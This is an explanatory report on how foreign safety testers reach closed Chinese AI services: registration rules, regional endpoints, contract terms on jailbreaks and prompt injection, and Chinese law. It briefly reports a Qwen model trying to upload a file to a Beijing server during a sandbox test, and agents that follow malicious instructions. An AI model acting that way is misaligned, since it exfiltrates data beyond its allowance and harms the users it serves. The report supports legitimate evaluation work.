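# Testing closed Chinese AI services from abroad: registration rules, region locks, data security and government bans

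## What a closed Chinese AI service is, and who tests one from abroad

A closed Chinese AI service is an AI model that a company in China runs on its own computers and does not release, so outsiders can use it only through the company's app or programming interface. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out in November 2026, and Doubao Seed 2.1 from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, are both closed. Governments abroad want to know whether such models could help someone attack a computer network, and businesses want to know whether they can safely build on them. The testing is ordinary technical work, but getting access is awkward because a foreign tester needs an account with a Chinese provider, must accept that provider's contract, and may be subject to a government that has banned the product.

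### Weights, apps and APIs

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, explains that people can then run the model on their own computers, study how it works and modify it. A tester who runs the model in-house keeps the test questions away from the developer. The tester can also examine the model's internal computation, and strip out the safety training to see what the model can do without it. Because the file stays the same, the tester can repeat an experiment months later on exactly the same model.

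The developer of a closed service keeps the model file to itself. A tester sends text and reads the reply, but has to infer everything else or take it on trust, including which version of the model produced the reply.

"Service" covers several products. The simplest is the consumer app, where a person types into a chat window. An app usually adds hidden instructions, web search and a memory of earlier chats to the model, so an odd answer may come from these additions. An API (application programming interface) is the channel for programs. A script specifies a model, sends a query and gets the answer back as data, and it can do this thousands of times. An endpoint is the network address where programs reach the API, and one provider may run several, for instance one for mainland China and another for everyone else. Developers usually buy API access through a cloud platform, which handles the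 accounts, access keys and bills.

Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max in all these forms. On its QwenCloud platform, the model costs $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). The same model runs inside Alibaba's Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder apps. ByteDance's platform is Volcano Engine. *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) puts its traffic at 180 trillion tokens a day and its share of China's public-cloud market for AI models at 49.5%.

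### Which flagships are closed

Qwen4-Max is the clearest current case of a closed Chinese AI service. Alibaba has announced no plan to publish the model's weights. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) reports that the company opened a limited preview on 11 November 2026 and general access on 16 November. Alibaba has promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, but EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that the company gave no date.

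Closing the weights looks more like a return to Alibaba's habit than the departure from earlier Qwen flagships that Stan describes. Alibaba had never published the weights of a Max model until Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), and it closed the line again one model later. A tester can't treat the open Qwen3.8-Max as a stand-in for its successor. Both have 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights, but Alibaba redesigned three parts of the architecture for the newer model.

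ByteDance released Seed 2.1 on 23 June 2026, and it still appears to be the company's newest flagship text model. Outsiders reach it through the Doubao chatbot, the coding tool TRAE and the Volcano Engine API (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). It comes in Pro and Turbo versions, plus one called Evolving that ByteDance can update every week (DoNews, 2026, *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型*), so a month of tests on Evolving would probably cover about four different models.

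Foreign analysts can easily miss ByteDance. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assesses the systems of "China's seven leading AI developers": Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. ByteDance is not among them, despite its Volcano Engine's share of the Chinese market.

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is on the open side of the line, with a complication. It open-sourced V4 in a preview release, then put out the official V4-Pro through its API, app and website on 13 August, as Reuters reported in *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). A month later it began phasing V4-Pro out. Since 14 September DeepSeek's API has answered every request for V4-Pro with a newer model, V4.1-Flash, an arrangement that DeepSeek (2026) said would last until V4.1-Pro launches. This is the reverse of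 the Qwen4-Max problem. V4's weights remain public, yet a tester who asks DeepSeek's own service for V4-Pro by name gets something else. Whoever wants the real thing has to run the weights or find a host that does, and should check whether the download holds the preview or the August version. DeepSeek has kept publishing since: V4.1-Flash-1017, which TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) dates to 17 October, is on DeepSeek's Hugging Face page under the permissive MIT licence. (Hugging Face is the main public library of AI models.)

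Developers switch between closed and open releases. Baidu, the search company, pursued a closed strategy for years and then published the weights of some of its flagships, as Stanford HAI notes. The Chinese state could also change which models are closed. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed that developers get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The rule is still only a proposal, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the reaction to it was overblown, since the text provides for automatic approval of open-source technology. Because a model's status can change, any list of closed flagships needs checking again on the day a test begins.

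### Twelve days as a service

Some models are closed only for a while. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights 12 days later, on 4 November. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the dates in Beijing time, as 24 October and 5 November. Until the weights were published, outsiders could test the model only as a service. Afterwards, anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face and deploy the model independently, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

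A university group writing a paper on Kimi K3.1 Pro could reasonably wait for the weights, because Moonshot had promised at launch to release them. Waiting would not be reasonable for Qwen4-Max. A government that wants early warning has less time. CNAS recommends that the US Department of Commerce publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that deadline would have fallen on 26 October, nine days before the weights appeared. Under such a rule, evaluators would have to use Moonshot's service even for a model whose weights the company had promised to release.

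Even a published model can be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision of two bytes each. 问舟 notes that even heavy compression to half a byte per parameter leaves 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than forty 32-gigabyte gaming graphics cards. The compressed model may also behave a little differently from the original, which is a problem when testing its behaviour. A researcher without a data centre will therefore need a hosted service even for an open model, but can choose among several hosts, including some outside China.

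### What a tester needs from the service

At a minimum, a tester needs an account that stays open for the whole evaluation. A serious evaluation includes hundreds of tasks, each repeated several times to average out random variation, and often takes weeks. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, the tester has only half the data and may be unable to collect the rest under the same conditions.

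The volume of testing also matters, though money seldom limits it. Qwen4-Max costs an average of $1.67 per task on Work360, Alibaba's internal benchmark of office tasks, according to Stan. At that price, running 500 tasks five times each would cost about $4,200, which an institute can easily afford but a lone researcher would find hard to pay. A provider's cap on how many queries an account may send per minute can be the tighter limit.

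The tester also needs unmodified outputs, meaning answers that come from the named model and aren't rewritten before the tester receives them. DeepSeek's rerouting shows how easily a service can answer with a different model than the one named. DeepSeek at least announced the change, but a tester who missed the announcement would have kept recording V4.1-Flash's scores as V4-Pro's.

Permission is harder to get. Safety testing means sending prompts that no provider wants to see, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or text written to trick the model into ignoring its rules. CNAS cites a September 2025 finding by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. Measuring this requires sending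 many malicious instructions, which can look just like abuse to the provider.

Testers can't answer some questions by studying open weights, even though that is less trouble than testing a closed service. A provider can screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, and the software that does this doesn't come with the weights. Ordinary users get the model and the filters together, so a tester who wants to know what a user in Jakarta or Berlin can get out of the product has to test the deployed service.

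A tester can put the same prompts to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro service and to a private copy of the model's weights. Where the service refuses and the copy complies, the service's filters are a likely cause. Testers cannot make this comparison with Qwen4-Max, so when it refuses, they cannot easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. This uncertainty matters because Alibaba makes safety claims for the model. Stan reports that the company removed training data aimed at improving attack skills and added training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Outsiders can check the effect of those measures only by querying the service.

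### Who does the testing

The best-known testers are government institutes, such as CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Government institutes have tested models including Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. CNAS found that by June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. CNAS adds that the technical analyses were finished well before publication, so slow access to the models can't fully explain the delays.

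Institutes also hire private firms as contractors to write test questions or run whole evaluations. These contractors may fall under different rules from civil servants who do the same work.

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, said in October 2026 that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sandbox, an environment isolated from real systems. Stan mentions the case as part of the scrutiny that preceded Qwen4-Max. Cohere could detect the attempt because the upload was a separate, visible event. When an agent passes a file to a closed service's model, the file goes to the provider's servers as part of the query, so there may be no separate upload to notice. Arena, a company that ranks models on public leaderboards, relies on evidence from users instead. 问舟 reports that Arena placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 13th among all models in its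 agent ranking, based on more than 17,500 real working sessions.

The remaining testers are universities and independent researchers. A university has lawyers, an ethics board and often government grants with conditions. An independent researcher has none of these, so they need permission from fewer people but have nobody to help if the provider closes the account.

All testers face much the same questions in much the same order. They first need to know whether they can open an account, given the provider's demands for phone numbers and identity documents, and which regional version they will get. Next, they need to know whether the provider's terms and Chinese law allow hostile prompts. A US federal employee must also find out whether a ban applies and whether it has an exception for testing; the Department of Homeland Security, for example, has issued an order restricting DeepSeek in federal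 civilian procurement. Contractors, universities and testers in other countries need to know whether a ban covers them too. If the use is lawful, testers must decide which test material they are willing to let a Chinese company see, since a secret question may not stay secret once they have sent it. They then choose between the developer's own API, a reseller and, where one exists, a copy of the weights, and find some way to confirm which model answered. The government institutes have already worked through these questions, and their published evaluations show the compromises they accepted.

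## Opening an account: phone numbers, identity checks and regional versions

Whether a foreign tester can open an account depends mostly on which version of the service they try to join. ByteDance runs one developer platform for mainland China and another for everyone else, and Alibaba divides its platform into regions. The mainland versions have the strict identity checks, and Alibaba has listed Qwen4-Max in its mainland region.

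### The law behind the registration form

Chinese law requires online companies to identify their users, a practice usually called real-name registration. The main legal basis is Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law. It covers companies that connect phones and internet lines, and companies that offer "services such as information publication or instant messaging", as translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). These companies must collect true identity information from each customer at sign-up and refuse service to anyone who withholds it.

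Older guides call this Article 24. The amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the numbers of later articles by two. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* notes, for example, that the old Article 40 is now Article 42. Only the number has changed here, since the amendments left network operators' obligations as they were, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

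Article 26 also explains why providers so often ask for a Chinese phone number at registration. Chinese mobile operators must identify customers before connecting their phones, so a +86 number is already linked to a named person. Providers can't assume the same of a British or Brazilian number.

Lawmakers passed the original Cybersecurity Law in 2016, and Article 26 does not mention AI. A reply to a researcher's script is arguably not "information publication", since only the researcher sees it, but Chinese companies may not want to rely on that argument. SiliconFlow, a Chinese platform that hosts models from several developers, cites the law as the reason for its real-name check. Customers who skip the check cannot add money to their accounts or request invoices.

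A later regulation, the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", fits AI much better. Deep synthesis is a Chinese legal term for generating text, images, sound or video with AI, and the definition includes question-and-answer dialogue. The provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 9 requires providers to verify each user's identity "through means such as" a mobile number, an identity card number, a uniform social credit code (the registration number of a Chinese organisation) or the state's online identity service. A foreigner living abroad will probably have none of these. But the words "such as" leave the list open, so a provider that refuses passports seems to be making its own choice. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

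The third text is the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, which matters to a foreign tester because services offered only abroad are not covered. Article 22 counts an API as a service. The Measures require a service agreement with each registered user but do not themselves require an identity check.

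According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft Measures covered companies serving the domestic public directly or indirectly, but the final version covers only direct service. The Measures also exempt research and internal use, as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) points out. This exemption frees a university from a provider's duties if it uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, but it does not exempt ByteDance from checking the identity of a professor who wants a Volcano Engine account.

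### Why companies run separate versions

The Interim Measures require providers that serve the mainland public to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", label generated images and video, and report illegal content to the authorities. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. A company with a single worldwide service would have to run the whole service by these rules, but the Measures do not cover a separate service for customers abroad.

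Under Article 20 of the Measures, the internet regulator can have services from outside the mainland blocked if they break Chinese rules. This gives companies with separate domestic and international versions a reason to keep mainland users off the international one and to check who joins the domestic one. Chinese law does not require companies to split their services this way.

The Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, applies to networks inside mainland China, whatever the user's nationality. The translators at CSET note that the Chinese term for "within the PRC" excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Canadian who rents a server in Beijing is using a network inside China. Alibaba Cloud applies the law this way, requiring customers of its international website to complete real-name registration before they buy or use a service in a mainland region. The website checks this when the customer selects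 the region.

In January 2026 Alibaba's developer platform, Model Studio, had three regions: Beijing, Singapore and Virginia. Each region has its own network address and its own storage location for prompts and answers, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026). The Singapore region can use computers anywhere except mainland China. In the Virginia region, only models whose names end in "-us" are restricted to computers in the United States, and the others can run anywhere in Alibaba's global pool. Alibaba Cloud now lists prices for Germany and Japan too.

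An account in one region does not give a tester access to every model. Access keys, the passwords that programs use, work only in their own region, and the available models differ by region, according to Alibaba Cloud's *What is Model Studio*. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max, a flagship from May 2026, in both Beijing and Singapore, according to Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-max*. Qwen4-Max appears to be offered only in Beijing. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists it under Beijing on 16 November 2026, with "Chinese mainland" as its service area, and the sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *Model service overview* sends queries to a Beijing address.

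Foreigners may still not have to go through Beijing. Alibaba quotes a price in US dollars for Qwen4-Max on QwenCloud, which would be odd if it sold the model only to mainland customers. The best first step is to check the Singapore model list. If Qwen4-Max isn't on it, testers who want to use Model Studio will have to register under their real name and have their data stored in Beijing.

### Where a foreign tester can get stuck

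Registration usually starts with a phone number. Some platforms accept only Chinese numbers, some accept any number, and some may need only an email address. A platform that accepts a foreign number may still require an identity document later, so an evaluator should complete the whole sign-up process before planning a test that depends on it.

Individuals typically prove their identity with an identity card, and organisations with a business licence or registration code. A foreign government institute normally has no Chinese business licence. Each provider decides whether to accept a passport or foreign company papers, so it is worth asking before applying. On Tencent's international cloud site, individuals need verification to join promotions or to register the account and its resources under a personal name. Other accounts can stay unverified, according to Tencent Cloud's *Individual Identity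 Verification* (2026), but they may still be unable to call Tencent's newest model.

Testers who pass every identity check can still be unable to pay. JadeGate's *Chinese LLM API Authentication* (2026), a third-party guide, quotes a developer who complained on GitHub that they could pay Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI by card, "but not DeepSeek". DeepSeek replied that this might be possible in the future. The guide says foreign customers had to use PayPal instead, which is not available in every country. A university can take longer to arrange a payment method outside its normal purchasing system than to open the account.

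Providers also use geofencing, which means allowing or refusing a service based on where the user seems to be. They can infer this from the phone number, the payment card and the IP address, a network address that shows roughly where a connection comes from. The IP address is a crude signal, since a researcher in Oslo who runs tests on a rented server in Frankfurt will appear to be in Germany. An institute should tell the provider where its staff and servers are, so that an unexpected address does not look like an attempt to get round a region lock.

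App stores add another barrier on phones, because each account is tied to a country and the store shows only the apps that developers have released there. The deep synthesis provisions also require app stores to check a service's security assessment and filings. A tester in Berlin may therefore find only the international app, and its results would not show what a user in Shanghai gets.

Renting someone else's Chinese phone number or documents is not a solution, because it would get around a legal identity check and the tester could not describe the method honestly in a published evaluation.

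### Registration by provider

Guides written by outsiders differ on ByteDance, which runs Volcano Engine for China and BytePlus for international users. JadeGate tested sign-up from the United States in March 2026 and called ByteDance's models "effectively walled off" because Volcano Engine required a Chinese phone number and an identity card. JadeGate's guide recommends gateways, companies that resell access to other developers' models, and does not mention BytePlus.

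Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 Now Live* describes BytePlus ModelArk as the direct route for developers outside China. This claim is more believable because Atlas Cloud resells models and has little to gain from sending customers directly to ByteDance. Opper's *BytePlus*, a page from another gateway, also describes ModelArk as ByteDance's own commercial route to the Seed models. The models run in Malaysia, and some are also available from Ireland.

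BytePlus also offers at least part of the current generation. Documentation from TanStack, a maker of tools for web developers, shows how to call a model named "dola-seed-2-1-turbo-260628" through BytePlus. If the last six digits are a date, this is a version from 28 June 2026, five days after ByteDance launched Seed 2.1 in China. A tester who wants Seed 2.1 Pro or Evolving still needs to check for each by name, because "Seed 2.1" may not mean the same model on both platforms.

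In the table, "unconfirmed" means the entry does not come from the provider's own documentation. Dates show when the evidence is from, and several entries are old enough that they may be out of date.

| Platform | What registration needs | International endpoint | Newest model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Volcano Engine | Chinese phone number and identity card (unconfirmed) | No: this is the mainland platform | Seed 2.1 | JadeGate, March 2026 |
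| ByteDance, BytePlus ModelArk | Unconfirmed | Yes: Malaysia, some models in Ireland (unconfirmed) | Seed 2.1 Turbo; Pro and Evolving unconfirmed | Opper, undated; TanStack, undated |
| Alibaba Cloud Model Studio | Real-name registration for Beijing; email and phone elsewhere (unconfirmed) | Yes: Singapore and Virginia, with prices also listed for Germany and Japan | Qwen4-Max in Beijing; elsewhere unconfirmed | Alibaba Cloud, January 2026; Alibaba Cloud, November 2026 |
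| Baidu | Chinese phone number; Alipay or bank transfer (unconfirmed) | None (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | JadeGate, March 2026 |
| Tencent Cloud | Identity verification for promotions and personal-name registration | Yes (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | Tencent Cloud, June 2026; JadeGate, March 2026 |
| Moonshot | Email or phone; credit card (unconfirmed) | Yes (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | JadeGate, March 2026 |
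| Zhipu / Z.ai | Email on the international platform; perhaps a Chinese phone number on the domestic one (unconfirmed) | Yes (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | JadeGate, March 2026 |
| MiniMax | Email and phone, then manual approval in 2–3 business days (unconfirmed) | Yes (unconfirmed) | Unconfirmed | JadeGate, March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Email; PayPal, from $5 (unconfirmed) | Open to foreign users (unconfirmed) | V4.1-Flash | JadeGate, March 2026; DeepSeek's September 2026 notice |

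If JadeGate is right, Baidu is the hardest of these companies for a foreigner to reach directly. Its ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so a tester who cannot register cannot download the weights and run the model instead.

The countries that each company excludes from its text models are unconfirmed, so a tester should ask before buying credit. The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries* reports that BytePlus excluded the United States when it released that video model, over which ByteDance was in legal disputes with Disney, Netflix and other American studios. An American customer of BytePlus could therefore have been unable to use one of its main products for reasons unrelated to Chinese identity law.

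### Consumer apps

A tester with a working API account may still be unable to use the consumer app that ordinary people in China use. Sign-up pages for these apps can also be misleading. In January 2025, a report spread that Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok, had opened registration to foreigners, but TechNode found that the sign-up page had always let people enter foreign phone numbers.

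A foreigner could get through Douyin's first screen but could not then verify the account with a foreign passport. Verification required a Chinese identity card, a Hong Kong or Macau travel permit, or a permanent residence permit for foreigners.

ByteDance vice president Li Liang responded on the social network Weibo that an overseas IP address does not make someone an international user. He also described groups that created fake foreign profiles by reposting videos from abroad. Douyin said it had removed more than 10,000 fraudulent accounts. The company therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a legal one, to be suspicious of users who appeared to be foreign.

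The Douyin case shows why an app's acceptance of foreign phone numbers is weak evidence that a foreigner can use it. But Douyin is a video app, and its rules from early 2025 may not apply to the Doubao chatbot now. For most safety tests, the API is the better choice anyway. An evaluator who wants to know what Chinese users see may need a partner in China who has their own properly verified account, if the provider's terms allow this.

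### China's proposed export controls

In July 2026 it looked as if the Chinese government, rather than each company, might decide whether foreigners could use Chinese AI services. Officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times.

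The export proposal of 16 October is much milder for testers. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) prints in full the commerce ministry's answers to questions about it. According to the ministry, foreign use through an API, app or website would fall outside the controls, even if the model behind the service is on the restricted list. The controls concern restricted technology leaving China, and a query from London to a server in Beijing does not move the model.

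The restricted list would include many flagship models. A model would qualify if it used at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for capability. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, counts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 as large enough. The proposal exempts technology that is already public, which helps Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max because they are open. It would not help ERNIE 5.0 or Qwen4-Max, which is also above the size limit, because both are closed.

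Despite the exemption for APIs, the controls could still affect models served from Singapore. Alibaba has to put a copy of such a model on computers outside mainland China, and the ministry says the controls cover deploying a restricted model abroad. A company using its own overseas cloud could qualify for automatic approval, so the burden might be light. A foreign cloud company hosting a closed Chinese model would have a weaker claim to automatic approval. If approvals were slow, the newest models could reach the Beijing endpoint well before the international ones, and foreign testers who wanted them would again face the real-name rules. Alibaba's Beijing listing for Qwen4-Max fits that pattern, but there is no evidence that the proposal caused it.

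While the government works on the final rules, companies already have to register when they sell technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let control of it pass to a foreign party. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered their open releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. People abroad were already using DeepSeek, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), so registration did not first open the companies' services to foreigners.

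Public comment on the proposal closed on 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A tester planning a long evaluation should check whether a final version has been published, and particularly whether the wording on API access has changed.

### The provider learns who is testing

Testers lose their anonymity when they register. A provider that knows an account belongs to a government safety institute could send that account's queries to a more cautious version of the model, tighten the filters, or assign staff to read the transcripts. Any of these would spoil a test meant to show what ordinary customers receive. The registration rules make such treatment possible, but they are not evidence that any provider has done it.

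A provider might instead help an institute finish the test by raising its query limit or relaxing automatic abuse checks. The evaluator would then have to report this in the results, because a normal customer might have lost the account after the tenth malicious prompt.

Identity verification can be permanent. According to Tencent Cloud's *Public Aspects* (2026), customers can correct their details at most once every 30 days but can never return an account to unverified status. An employee who registers with a personal document may therefore remain linked to the work after leaving the institute. Registering as an organisation, where the provider allows it, is safer for staff but makes the institute's identity even clearer to the provider.

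Registering with only an email address reveals less about the user, but payment may reveal the rest. A university credit card or a request for an invoice identifies the university.

The Cybersecurity Law also requires mainland providers to keep network logs for at least six months and to help police and state security agencies with lawful investigations. The deep synthesis provisions require providers to review what users type, automatically or by hand. Under the Interim Measures, providers must keep inputs confidential and may not collect unnecessary personal information or illegally pass usage records to others, but these rules don't stop the provider itself from recognising a tester.

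A tester can look for special treatment by comparing results from the developer's API with results from a gateway, although the two may differ for other reasons. Registering under a fake name would be worse than accepting the risk of special treatment, because the institute would be breaking rules it had agreed to and the provider could close the account. An institute that uses its real name can at least ask the provider for written permission before sending any hostile prompts.

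## What providers' terms and Chinese law say about hostile testing

A tester who asks a model for bomb-making instructions, to see whether it refuses, probably breaks the provider's terms. The contracts of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot don't appear to make a general exception for safety testing, although DeepSeek and Moonshot allow use for research. The most likely penalty is a closed account. Chinese law adds other risks, mainly for people who are in China or travel there.

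### Which contract a tester signs

Alibaba's contract depends on where the customer is and which platform they use. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Cloud Customer Agreement* (2026), British customers contract with a company in London, German customers with one in Amsterdam, American customers with one in Delaware, and customers in most other countries with one in Singapore. Disputes go to arbitration in Singapore by default, but British customers get English law and English courts. Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement* (2018), the parent contract for the mainland platform, is with Alibaba Cloud Computing Co., Ltd. Someone who has to use the Beijing region to reach Qwen4-Max may therefore sign a different contract from someone who buys the same model through QwenCloud.

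Moonshot AI also has separate terms for international and mainland users. The international version of its *Terms of Service* (2026) is a contract with a Singapore company under Singapore law, and it sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore after 60 days of negotiation. The mainland version applies Chinese law and sends disputes to the court at the Beijing company's seat. If the mainland version's Chinese and English texts conflict, the Chinese text prevails.

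DeepSeek makes no such split in its current terms. DeepSeek (2026) applies mainland Chinese law to all its users and lets either side sue in the court that covers the company's registered office in Hangzhou. API customers also accept the *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 29 April. Yet DeepSeek (2025) still shows American users API terms dated 20 January 2025, which name two operating companies instead of one. DeepSeek can change its API terms with seven days' notice, so the contract may change during a long evaluation. Testers should save a copy of the terms when they register and check for updates.

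Which terms apply depends on the seller as well as the developer. Databricks, an American cloud company that hosts Kimi models, has its own short terms for them that forbid using the models to build competitors. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* name a separate company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., as the operator of its API platform. ByteDance's customers are subject to the terms of Volcano Engine or BytePlus, depending on which they join.

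### What the terms forbid

The table compares the international terms of Alibaba and Moonshot with DeepSeek's terms. Moonshot's terms cover the Kimi app and website, so a tester using its API should also check for separate developer terms.

| | Alibaba Cloud (QwenCloud) | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI (Kimi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Malware, obscenity, anything against public security or "national harmony" | Hateful, sexual or violent content; instructions for crimes | Promoting or assisting crime, terrorism, child abuse or violence |
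| Bypassing safeguards | Grounds for suspension | No attacks on models; no probing for vulnerabilities without permission | No adversarial prompts, prompt injection or disguised wording |
| Automated querying | Allowed through the API; no scraping | Allowed through the API; no copying of content by robots | Written permission needed if a program imitates a human user; no mass sending of similar requests |
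| Use of outputs | Allowed, except to build competing products | Allowed, including for academic research and training other models | User owns them; no competing models |
| Publication | AI label where the law requires one | Check accuracy, label as AI-generated, leave out prohibited content | No removal of AI labels |
| Suspension | Immediate, once notified | No prior notice for API customers | No prior notice; possible ban on registering again |
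| Law and forum | Singapore arbitration by default; English courts for British customers | Mainland Chinese law; court in Hangzhou | Singapore law and arbitration |

DeepSeek forbids customers from using its services to "generate, express or promote" listed content, including instructions for a crime. If a tester asks a plain question about making a weapon and the model refuses, the tester can argue that nobody broke the rule because the model generated no instructions, but that argument is much weaker if the model answers. Alibaba's rule also covers content that the customer submits, so the question alone could be a breach.

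Sending plain harmful requests is safer for testers than using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Moonshot's international terms ban adversarial prompts, including random characters and homophones used to get past filters. Its mainland terms ban jailbreak attacks by name. Customers using Alibaba's Try AI feature must promise that their prompts contain no "prompt injections" and nothing likely to make the system behave unexpectedly. This would rule out many prompts sent out of ordinary curiosity, as well as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

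Alibaba and DeepSeek also prohibit probing their systems for vulnerabilities. These clauses seem aimed at network intruders, and a chat prompt doesn't obviously count as probing a network. But DeepSeek explicitly bars customers from attacking its models, so a tester can't safely assume that prompts are exempt.

None of the three contracts appears to ban publishing a refusal rate, but two of DeepSeek's clauses could pose a risk. The first prohibits "monopolistic and unfair competition behaviors". *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray on an earlier version of the terms, warned that DeepSeek could read this as a ban on benchmarking if it considered the practice anti-competitive. That risk is lower for a university than for a rival AI company.

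The second clause, in the API terms, forbids customers to associate DeepSeek's brand with content that is illegal, vulgar or "politically sensitive". A paper on how DeepSeek's models answer questions about Tiananmen Square would have to name the company next to politically sensitive content. The clause is part of a section on misleading uses of the brand, such as false claims of partnership, so applying it to research would require a strained reading. Still, DeepSeek treats any breach of that section as fundamental and reserves the right to end the contract and keep the customer's unspent balance.

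Under the mainland terms for Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud lets customers use free-trial outputs only to evaluate the model's performance and bars them from giving those outputs to anyone else in any form. A team could test the model for free but could not publish its answers or share them with a co-author at another university.

The provider decides whether a customer has broken the rules. Alibaba can suspend a customer it thinks is likely to breach the agreement. DeepSeek may report suspected illegal activity to the authorities and claim its investigation and legal costs. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026) make customers fully responsible for the consequences of using its AI services. Despite these powers, a provider that objects to a university's prompts would probably just close the account.

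### China's duty to act against users

Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must respond, for instance by warning the user, limiting the functions they can use or ending their service. The provider must also keep records and report the user to the authorities.

This duty binds the provider wherever the user is, but only for services offered to the mainland public. A foreign tester using a mainland endpoint may be affected, while one using a separate international service probably won't be. Asking a question to measure refusals is not clearly illegal. Even so, a provider may report the tester as a precaution, because it has more to fear from the regulator than from a tester's complaint. There appear to be no public reports of a foreign model tester being punished after such a referral.

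Chinese law does not treat hostile testing as suspicious in itself. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, providers must keep at least 2,000 questions for testing generated content, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the second set.

China also has a domestic industry for this work. 布兰矩阵, a Shanghai company, sells attack tests on language models to business customers, and its *Orbital Supervision 模型安全评测平台 用户使用协议（企业版）* (2026) cites the Interim Measures among the laws that apply. In academic research, *M3-SafetyBench*, by 杨, 程 and colleagues, proposes a safety benchmark for Chinese-language models. Its funding includes state grants and a research fund backed by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Such testing is routine in China, so a foreign tester's difficulty is getting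 authorisation.

### The vulnerability rules

China's 2021 provisions on network product vulnerabilities, which cover security flaws in hardware and software, are stricter. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. People who find flaws generally may not publish them before the company has a fix, and may not release tools designed to exploit them. Article 9 also prohibits passing undisclosed flaws to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's maker.

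The provisions do not mention AI models, so it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under them. A bug that lets one customer read another's prompts clearly would count, while a refusal rate almost certainly would not, because it doesn't show anyone how to break into a system. A prompt that reliably disables a model's safeguards is harder to classify, and a cautious tester would treat it as a vulnerability.

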